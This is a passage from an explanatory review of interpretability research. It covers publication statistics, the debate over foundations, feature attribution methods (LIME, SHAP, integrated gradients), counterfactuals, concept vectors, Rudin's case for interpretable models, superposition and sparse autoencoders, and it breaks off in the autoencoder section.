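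The breakdown by conference is useful because it applies the same questions to consecutive years. Each cell below gives the earlier year's percentage, then the later year's.

| Share of papers with | NeurIPS, 2023 and 2024 | ICML, 2023 and 2024 | ICLR, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new method as main contribution | 75, 80 | 76, 75 | 75, 80 |
| A formal definition | 7, 7 | 16, 10 | 14, 11 |
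| Faithfulness experiments | 49, 52 | 58, 53 | 63, 61 |
| A user study | 11, 11 | 11, 9 | 11, 11 |
| Mechanistic interpretability as topic | 18, 23 | 8, 17 | 20, 30 |
| Feature attribution as topic | 18, 11 | 24, 25 | 15, 15 |

Mechanistic interpretability was the only category in the table that rose at all three conferences, but one year is a short time in which to see a trend.

The 77% is within the earlier period's range of 63% to 86%. The two counts measure slightly different things, since Nauta and colleagues included any paper that introduced a method, even if the method was not the main contribution. Still, the counts don't suggest that researchers have moved away from proposing methods.

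None of the earlier reviews counted definitions, so it is impossible to tell whether 11% is an improvement. The figure may also make the field look vaguer than it is, because only a mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability itself counted. A paper on counterfactual explanations might include an exact definition of a counterfactual, as the smallest change to an input that alters the output, and still not count. On the other hand, about a fifth of the papers emphasised theory, but Moshkovitz and colleagues found on closer inspection that the theory usually dealt with side issues.

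Tests of faithfulness are the most likely area of progress. The 56% refers to tests of faithfulness, whereas Nauta and colleagues' 58% covered quantitative tests of any property, and correctness was not among the two properties that researchers tested most. If more than half of recent papers do test faithfulness, that is a clear advance, but some of the difference may come from vocabulary. Authors sometimes say "faithful" when they mean that a surrogate model reproduces the original model's predictions, which Nauta and colleagues would have classified as output-completeness.

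Moshkovitz and colleagues also applied their questions to papers from two 2025 conferences, identifying 79 relevant papers at CVPR (computer vision) and 108 at ACL (language). New methods were the main contribution in 77% of the CVPR papers and 66% of the ACL papers. None of the CVPR papers and 4% of the ACL papers had a formal definition. User studies appeared in 19% of the CVPR papers and 20% of the ACL papers, a higher share than at the machine learning conferences. These percentages match whole numbers of papers only if they were calculated from about 26 CVPR papers and 56 ACL papers, so the user-study rates probably represent 5 papers at CVPR and 11 at ACL.

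### Why 22%, 11% and 0.7% are not a trend

The lowest figure for the share of explainable AI papers that test explanations with people is 0.7%, from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, by Ashley Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They searched Scopus for titles and abstracts that contained "XAI" or placed a word such as "explainable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". After excluding reviews, they had 18,254 papers. They then kept only the 253 papers in which "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". They read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested explanations with people. The 0.7% is those 128 papers as a share of all 18,254.

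Put in order of date, the three rates look like a collapse, but they come from very different counts.

| Count | Papers in the denominator | How the user studies were found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers that introduced a method at twelve conferences, 2014 to 2020 | People read each paper | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers on explaining models at three conferences, 2023 to 2025 | A language model answered a question about each paper | 11% |
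| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers in Scopus that matched XAI terms, over about a decade | A keyword filter, then people read 253 papers | 0.7% |

The 0.7% is a minimum because a paper could enter the final group only if its title or abstract contained one of the required phrases. These did not include "user study", perhaps the most common name for such an experiment. The search also missed papers that described an experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues reasonably point out that the rate would be only 7% even if they had missed nine-tenths of the evaluations, but they did not check a sample of the excluded papers to see how many they had missed.

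Other searches suggest that they missed many user studies. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a survey by Peters and colleagues that found 220 user studies of XAI from 2012 to 2022, and another by Rong and colleagues that found 97 from 2018 to 2022. In healthcare alone, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers, 80 of them from 2019 or later. The number of experiments with people has clearly grown, even if their share of the literature has not.

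The denominator of 18,254 papers is also very broad, because it includes papers that use an explanation method to study a scientific question. Experts can check the discoveries in such papers directly, so testing how well people understand the explanation may be unnecessary. Suh and colleagues accept this exception but believe such papers are a small minority.

The fall from 22% to 11% is harder to dismiss, since both counts come from leading conferences. The difference in denominators explains little of it. Even if every user study in Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample came from a paper that proposed a method, the rate among method papers would be 11 out of 77, or about 14%, still well below 22%. The choice of conferences probably matters more. Nauta and colleagues included conferences on computer vision, language and web search as well as the three machine learning conferences, and the rates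 of about 20% at CVPR and ACL in 2025 are close to their 22%. But those 2025 rates are based on very few papers, so a real decline remains possible.

Neither sample shows the increase that the early reviews called for. The rate stayed at about 20% from 2016 to 2020 in one and at about 11% from 2023 to 2025 in the other.

Some of the user studies counted were also poor. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part and 3 gave only an approximate number. Some consulted two or three experts. Others simply asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously bad alternative. Knowing about the lack of attention to users did not seem to help much. Of the 253 papers, 11 cited Miller and colleagues' 2017 complaint about it, and only 6 of those included an evaluation with people.

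### Counting work on language models

Much of the recent work concerns language models, and ordinary literature searches miss a lot of it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 23 publications from 2024 when they searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning". They explain that many researchers published on blogs and forums, which such databases do not list, and that others do similar work without using the term. The phrase also returns papers on mechanisms in biology and physics.

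Khanbayov and Kurban labelled 13 papers as mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Those 100 were still only 0.5% of the papers the five conferences accepted in 2025. The true number is uncertain. Moshkovitz and colleagues' 19% would be more than 100 papers from three conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024, whereas Khanbayov and Kurban labelled only 40 from five conferences in those two years. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to identify papers by topic, which evidently finds many that Khanbayov and Kurban's keyword labels miss.

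User studies are a less natural test for this work, because its usual aim is to find out what happens inside a network. A better question is whether the experiments support the claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on mechanistic interpretability, published between 2021 and 2026. It ranks evidence on a ladder with three rungs:

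- Observation can show that something in the network goes along with a behaviour. For example, a simple classifier may be able to read the sentiment of a sentence from the activations.
- Intervention can show that changing a component changes the output.
- Counterfactual evidence can support stronger claims, such as that a component is necessary or that a circuit is the only one responsible.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, placed both the method and the wording of each claim on this ladder. In 53.5% of cases, the wording was at least one rung higher than the method. In a typical paper, researchers changed some components, saw the behaviour change and claimed to have found "the circuit", although other circuits might produce the same behaviour. The average rate of overclaiming was 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in papers on practical applications.

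The figure is uncertain. It falls to 47% if phrases like "the circuit" count as convention, and seven language models that repeated the coding agreed only moderately. The study warns against citing its result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable, since it measures only how they are worded. For 150 of the 186 claims, researchers had intervened in the network rather than only observing it. On this evidence, researchers in mechanistic interpretability routinely run experiments but often describe the results too strongly.

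### Should foundations come before methods?

Moshkovitz and colleagues use their counts to argue that researchers have developed methods before deciding what an explanation is for and how to tell whether it succeeds. They think those decisions should come first. As a result, each paper pursues a slightly different goal, which makes it hard to compare methods or build on earlier results.

Without an agreed definition of a good explanation, researchers have no clear basis for choosing the settings that shape one. LIME explains a prediction by approximating the model near one input, so the user must choose how large an area around that input to cover. A sparse autoencoder has a setting that limits how many internal features it may use at once. Changing either setting changes the explanation. Tests of faithfulness raise a similar problem. One test scrambles the model's parameters and checks whether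 the explanation changes, while another deletes the input features with the highest scores and checks whether the output changes. A method can pass one test and fail the other, and without an agreed definition of faithfulness, researchers cannot tell which result matters.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to keep developing methods, but to state a precise objective, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that matches the objective, name a real use and evaluate the method with people in that setting. They admit that possibly no single paper can meet all five demands. They also exempt research on models' internals that mainly aims at scientific understanding. This exemption weakens the link between their argument and their numbers, because much of the mechanistic interpretability research in their sample may qualify, and they do not count it separately.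 The 77% figure also does not prove an imbalance by itself, because most machine learning papers may propose methods, and Moshkovitz and colleagues give no comparison with other areas.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider three opposing views. One is that the field is too young for foundations. Many current methods are broken or misleading, so it may be better to throw them away and try new ones than to build a theory around them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that this takes too narrow a view of foundations. They mean clear goals and evaluations that future methods would also have to meet, not theorems about today's methods. This is a good answer, since researchers need a standard of success to know which methods to throw away.

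Critics argue that new methods bring quicker benefits, because practitioners can use a rough tool now and report what goes wrong, whereas foundational work may take years to produce anything they can apply. Proponents of foundational work reply that sound principles would eventually bring larger, more lasting gains and save effort on dead ends, but this is mostly a prediction. Their own survey gives the critics some support, because about three-quarters of the 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods said the methods had helped significantly or moderately.

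The last view is that agreement on interpretability might emerge through trial and error, just as deep learning engineers found designs that worked long before anyone could explain why. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning researchers could measure whether a new network labelled more images correctly, so they could keep what worked without understanding it. XAI has no comparable score, they argue, so more methods would add to the confusion.

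This is their strongest argument, but it supports better tests more directly than better definitions. Image recognition advanced without a formal definition of seeing because researchers shared a task and a way to score it. A benchmark that measured how much an explanation helps people find a model's errors could bring similar progress for one use of explanations, even if researchers never agreed on what an explanation is. Moshkovitz and colleagues list designing such benchmarks among the field's open problems.

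## Explaining predictions by input features, counterfactuals and simpler models

The best-known methods in the early reviews date from 2013 to 2017, and researchers still use or adapt all of them. Most explain one prediction at a time, either by scoring the input features or by describing a change to them that would alter the prediction. The methods share a difficulty: measuring how much a feature contributed requires deciding what the input would look like without it, and there is rarely one obvious choice.

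### LIME: a simple model near one input

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates a complex model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier, because it only has to run the model and record the outputs. It works in four steps:

1. The user divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
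2. LIME makes several thousand altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed, and runs the model on every copy.
3. It gives each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original input x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. It selects K parts and fits a linear model g to the complex model f, choosing the coefficients that make Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

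LIME outputs a list of K parts of the input, each with a positive or negative score. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages not used in training. LIME showed that one prediction depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that could not be detected from its accuracy score.

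Running the model thousands of times takes up most of the computing time. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

The user chooses the parts, the number of copies, the distance measure, σ and K. A bad choice of parts can make an explanation impossible. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", removing patches will not reveal why, because the whole picture is sepia. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of how good the fit is along with the explanation.

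LIME now has a poor reputation for stability, because a new set of random copies can produce different scores. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on several properties, giving LIME 1 for stability and 2 for each of three aspects of faithfulness. They based the ratings on their reading of the literature and revised them from drafts by ChatGPT, so the ratings summarise expert opinion rather than direct measurements.

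### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Researchers later applied the rule to models by treating the features as players and the output as the winnings.

Suppose a lender's model estimates the chance that a borrower will default. The borrower has missed a payment (feature A) and has high debts (feature B). To calculate the output without a feature, one can replace its value with that of a reference borrower, here someone with no missed payment and low debts. The model's output is then 0.2 with neither feature, 0.5 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.8 with both.

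Each feature's contribution depends on the order in which the features are added. If A comes first, it raises the output by 0.3, and B then raises it by another 0.3. If B comes first, it adds 0.1, and A then adds 0.5. The Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over both orders, which is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. These values sum to the full rise of 0.6.

With d features, the general formula is

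φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Using a different reference borrower changes the explanation for the same model and borrower. If the reference borrower has also missed a payment, the output starts at 0.5 and the two borrowers differ only in their debts.

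| Reference | Starting output | Score for A (missed payment) | Score for B (high debts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, low debts | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Missed payment, low debts | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A group made up equally of both | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Each row is a correct answer to a different question. But a lender that has to tell the borrower the main reason for the score would cite the missed payment if it used the first row, and the debts if it used either of the others. The borrower would probably never learn that the reason depended on a setting.

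Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which scores features by their Shapley values. They considered methods that, like LIME, give each feature a score and add the scores up. They wanted the scores to have three properties. The scores must sum to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination with other features. They proved that only Shapley values have all three.

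An exact calculation needs the output for every group of features, which means more than a million groups for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed KernelSHAP, which runs a regression like LIME's on a sample of the groups. It replaces LIME's distance weights with

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where M is the number of features, s is the number present in the group and C(M, s) is the number of groups of that size. Very small and very large groups count most. With ten features, a group of one has 70 times the weight of a group of five. If the regression used every group, it would return the exact Shapley values.

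For models made of decision trees, a later algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to compute exact Shapley values quickly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, states that TreeSHAP's running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. The survey also describes corrections for the bias in KernelSHAP's sampling.

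The uniqueness proof settles how to divide the credit once v is fixed, but it does not say how to fix v. When features are related, there are two main options, and each has an awkward consequence:

- The interventional option fills in absent features from a reference, regardless of the features that are present. It may run the model on impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.
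- The conditional option averages only over people who share the known features. It avoids impossible people, but it can give credit to a feature the model never uses, if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

Lundberg and Lee defined the conditional version of SHAP, but their practical approximations assume that features are independent, which amounts to using the interventional version. Experts still disagree about which is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, while Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for managing financial risk.

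Much of the recent progress on SHAP has come from making such choices explicit. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report feature scores, so that readers can see which assumptions produced them. Sovrano and colleagues give exact SHAP values the top rating of 5 both for including only features that matter and for leaving out only features that do not. The first rating seems generous, because the conditional option can include features that do not matter.

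### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

LIME and KernelSHAP use only the model's inputs and outputs. With a neural network, one can also compute the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if each input number changed slightly. Existing software can already do this because training relies on the same kind of calculation.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used gradients to make saliency maps. Given an image and a class, such as "dog", a single backward pass through the network computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel's colour channels. The map shows the largest absolute value across the channels at each pixel. The method takes very little computation and leaves the user almost nothing to choose. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned that a network is roughly linear close to any one image, so the gradient acts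 as the weights of a linear model.

A gradient can miss a feature's contribution because it describes only the effect of tiny changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is zero and x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

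Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

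In practice, the software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, each requiring one gradient. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 points. Users can check whether they have used enough points by seeing whether the scores add up to the expected total.

Sundararajan and colleagues used this method to find a design flaw in a network that predicted whether molecules would act on a biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The flaw was that the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

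The main choice is the baseline, which for images is usually a black picture. But a pixel that is black in the input image then has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so it scores zero however much it affects the network's output. That could be a serious problem if the object of interest is dark. Newer versions average over many baselines drawn from the data, or bend the path to avoid regions where the gradients are uninformative.

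Two well-founded methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. One example is a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because that input sets the minimum along the whole straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values split the credit equally, because raising either input alone from 0 leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

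Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argued that integrated gradients was the natural choice among methods that follow a path, because it is the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike. Others later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then gave four sets of axioms and proved that only integrated gradients satisfies each set within a defined class of methods. These results are theoretical progress, but they don't establish which set of axioms a user should want, and later proofs show that no attribution method can have every desirable property at once.

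### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected applicant may care less about how much each input feature contributed to the decision than about what would have led to a different one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a 2017 paper on automated decisions and European data protection law, proposed answering that second question directly with explanations of this form: the score was p because certain variables had certain values, and if they had had these other values, with everything else the same, the score would have been p′.

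The user supplies a model f, an input x and a desired output y′. An optimiser then looks for the closest input x′ that produces it:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the original input. The algorithm raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. Each explanation requires repeated gradient calculations, and the algorithm starts from several random points because a search can get stuck. Different starting points may also produce different counterfactuals, which is useful if the applicant cannot act on the first.

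The choice of distance d strongly affects which counterfactuals the algorithm finds. In one experiment, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their entrance exam score and their race. The researchers asked what would have to change for each student to have an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, and race restricted to its two valid values, the algorithm suggested a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Grade points span a much smaller range than exam scores, so a change that was large relative to that range still added little to the distance.

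The paper's preferred distance avoids this by dividing each change by a measure of how much that feature normally varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. Summing absolute rather than squared changes also favours solutions that alter only a few features. The first student's explanation became "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". A Black student's explanation included both a higher exam score and being white, which revealed that the network used race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way of changing the output.

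This version also treats the features as independent. For a model that predicted diabetes, one explanation gave the insulin level at which a woman's risk score would have been 0.51. That describes the model, but in a real patient a change in insulin might come with changes in other measurements, so her actual risk might not change as the score does. With images, a different problem is that a change too small for a person to see can change the label a network assigns.

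A more recent method, DiCE, searches for several varied counterfactuals at once and lets the user restrict which features may change. Sovrano and colleagues scored it 5 for naming only features that affect the output, but 1 for stability, because its search starts at random and can reach different solutions on different runs.

### Concept vectors

Feature scores are hard to use when the features are pixels, because people don't think about images pixel by pixel. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a method for measuring how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a model's predictions for a whole class of images, such as zebras.

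The user collects examples of the concept and random pictures for comparison, and chooses a layer of the network. The concept examples need not come from the training data, and some experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine. TCAV records the layer's activations for both sets and trains a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept examples.

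For each zebra picture x, TCAV then computes a sensitivity S(x) = ∇h · v, where h is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activations. A positive value means a small step in the striped direction v would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with positive sensitivity.

Any random set of pictures would also produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues trained the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random pictures. They kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. The method requires training many small classifiers and computing one gradient for each picture, but not retraining the network.

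The method confirmed some obvious associations, such as red with fire engines, but its results depend heavily on the examples used to define each concept. When Kim and colleagues built a vector for "CEO" and sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to it, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean a large effect, because TCAV counts only the sign of each sensitivity. A concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra picture would get the maximum score of 1.

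Of the methods described so far, TCAV is probably the closest to current research, because concept-based explanations were the most common topic in Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample. The largest change since 2017 is that researchers no longer have to think of every concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders search for directions in the activations without a list of examples, and researchers then have to work out what each direction means.

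### Models that people can read directly

All of these methods start from a finished model. The alternative is to build a model that is inherently interpretable. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes fully interpretable models from self-interpretable networks. A person can understand a fully interpretable model just by looking at it. The paper's examples are a small set of rules, a shallow decision tree and a linear model with few weights. A self-interpretable network gives true but incomplete information about how it reached its output.

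For tabular data, the main choices are rule lists and additive models, such as the stroke and pneumonia models described earlier. For images, designers usually settle for partial interpretability. A prototype network compares parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures and bases its label on the similarities. It might label a bird a sparrow because its head resembles the head of a sparrow in the training set. A person can see which parts matched, but a deep network still computes the similarity, and it may be unclear why two parts score as similar.

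A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of human concepts and then uses only those concepts to predict the label:

x → c → y

A model that grades arthritis from X-rays might first estimate concepts, such as whether there are bone spurs and whether the joint space is narrow, and then compute the grade from those estimates. If the final step is linear, the reader can see how much each concept contributed to the grade. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that value and see the new grade. However, someone has to label the concepts in the training data, and a fixed list of concepts leaves out information. Later versions add a channel for whatever the list misses, which improves the predictions, but the concepts then explain less of them.

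### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for decisions that deeply affect lives, and that explaining a black-box model afterwards makes matters worse. Much of the argument concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate someone's risk of being arrested again.

Rudin's first objection is that explanations can be unfaithful to the model they explain. If a simple model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it gets the black box's prediction wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people are affected. Even perfect agreement would not show that the two models use the same features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal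 history are correlated with race, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern while depending on race only through those two features.

This objection is strong against LIME and other methods that imitate the model with a simpler one, but weaker against some others. A counterfactual leaves a lot out, but it is true of the model, and anyone can check it by running the model.

Rudin also argues that explanations leave out information. A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were almost identical for the same picture of a dog. Similarly, a judge who does not know that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime cannot adjust for it properly. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, more than half of the forms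 will contain at least one error.

Rudin countered these approaches with a model of three if-then rules that used only age and the number of past crimes and predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. A judge can check the three rules by hand. Rudin thought the main obstacle to using such models was commercial, since a company can hardly charge for each use of such simple rules.

Rudin therefore proposed banning black boxes from high-stakes decisions unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021), Rudin and several co-authors expected such a rule to keep black boxes out of these decisions almost entirely. That is probably right, because proving that no such model exists is very hard. A more practical rule might require deployers to show that they seriously tried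 to build an interpretable model.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Rudin's proposal is much easier to accept if interpretable models are just as accurate. The best evidence that they are comes from tabular data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

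In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) still present accuracy and interpretability as opposing goals, but add that simple models are competitive on simple problems. The two sides are therefore closer than they sound, and disagree mainly about images, sound and text, where individual raw inputs mean little and a short list of rules would perform badly. Accuracy aside, Kim and colleagues noted that people who already have a model that works well may not want to pay for a new one.

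Language models are the hardest case for Rudin's argument, and a common reply is that nobody knows how to build one that is both competent and interpretable. That objection was fair in 2018 but is now only partly true. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys designs that include models split into modules and models that tie their internal representations to human concepts. Other researchers have trained small language models with most of their connections set to zero, which makes the remaining ones easier to trace.

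The most ambitious attempt so far may be Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model built by Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers built a concept bottleneck into it. They first created a list of more than 33,000 concepts and a system that labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text with them. Just before choosing the next words, the model passes its internal state through a layer of these concepts, plus channels for everything they miss. The score of each possible word is then an exact sum of contributions, and a user can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

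The design also helps with the problem of absent features. The model learned to fill in words hidden behind a special mask, so the mask gives feature attribution a baseline that appeared many times in training, unlike the black image used in integrated gradients.

Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of using less computing power in training, so Madsen and colleagues also trained matched models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The models' internal representations also matched human concepts better as the models got larger. This is good evidence against a steep trade-off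 between interpretability and performance, at least up to the sizes they tested.

Steerling-8B is still far from the kind of model Rudin wanted for courts. The concept layer holds about 4% of the parameters, and an ordinary, opaque network does most of the computation before it. A user can learn that the concept "contract law" raised the score of a word, but not how the network identified the text as being about contract law. In Li and colleagues' terms, the model is self-interpretable but not fully interpretable. A judge could check the three-rule model against a defendant's file in a minute, but could not check any language model nearly as quickly.

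## Neurons, internal features and circuits

Feature scores and counterfactuals relate a model's output to its input but leave out the computation in between. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain that computation. In an informal 2022 note, Chris Olah, an early researcher in the area, compared this to reverse engineering a compiled program without its source code. The network's parameters correspond to the program, and its activations to the contents of memory. An engineer would look for the program's variables, the places in memory that each hold one meaningful quantity. Researchers still disagree about where the equivalent variables are in a network.

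Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token separately. Both blocks add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, back to the stream.

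### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The neuron is the obvious candidate for a variable, and early researchers found neurons in image networks that responded to recognisable concepts. They also found many whose responses seemed to make no sense. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. In a language model, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a single neuron may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they can infer little about what the model has recognised from knowing that one is active.

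The leading explanation for polysemanticity has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one possible cause of it. For example, a network with two neurons might represent two features along the diagonals of the plane formed by the neurons' activations. Each neuron would respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

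A small example shows how superposition works. Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2)

The network stores an input by adding up the directions of the active features. It reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the other two it is cos 120° = −½. The network then replaces negative readings with zero, using a standard function called ReLU.

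| Active features | Readings for A, B, C | After cutting negative values |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network can read it out perfectly. When two are active, they interfere, and each reads out at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel, and the network cannot recover any of them. The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. If the features are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 0.03% of inputs, compared with half of all inputs if each is active half the time.

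If the two coordinates of the plane are neurons, both are polysemantic. The second neuron, for instance, is positive for B and negative for C. A real model has thousands of dimensions, which leave room for a great many almost perpendicular directions, so any two features interfere far less than in the plane.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data to find out when superposition occurs. One network had to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were often active, it represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and left out the other three. With sparser features, networks represented more features than they had dimensions, despite the resulting interference. These experiments show that superposition can occur, but not how much of the polysemanticity in large models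 comes from it, which became the central question of a dispute in 2026.

### Sparse autoencoders

Under the superposition hypothesis, a model can be thought of as a compressed version of a larger network in which each neuron stands for one concept, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the larger network's neurons from the smaller network's activations.

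An SAE takes an activation x, for example the 4,096 numbers that represent one token at one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. An encoder turns x into a much longer list f, with one entry for each internal feature in the dictionary. Eight entries for every dimension of x is a common size, which here gives about 33,000 features. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

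x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, the matrices W and the offsets b are parameters that the SAE learns, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one internal feature. In the classic version, training makes this loss as small as possible over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

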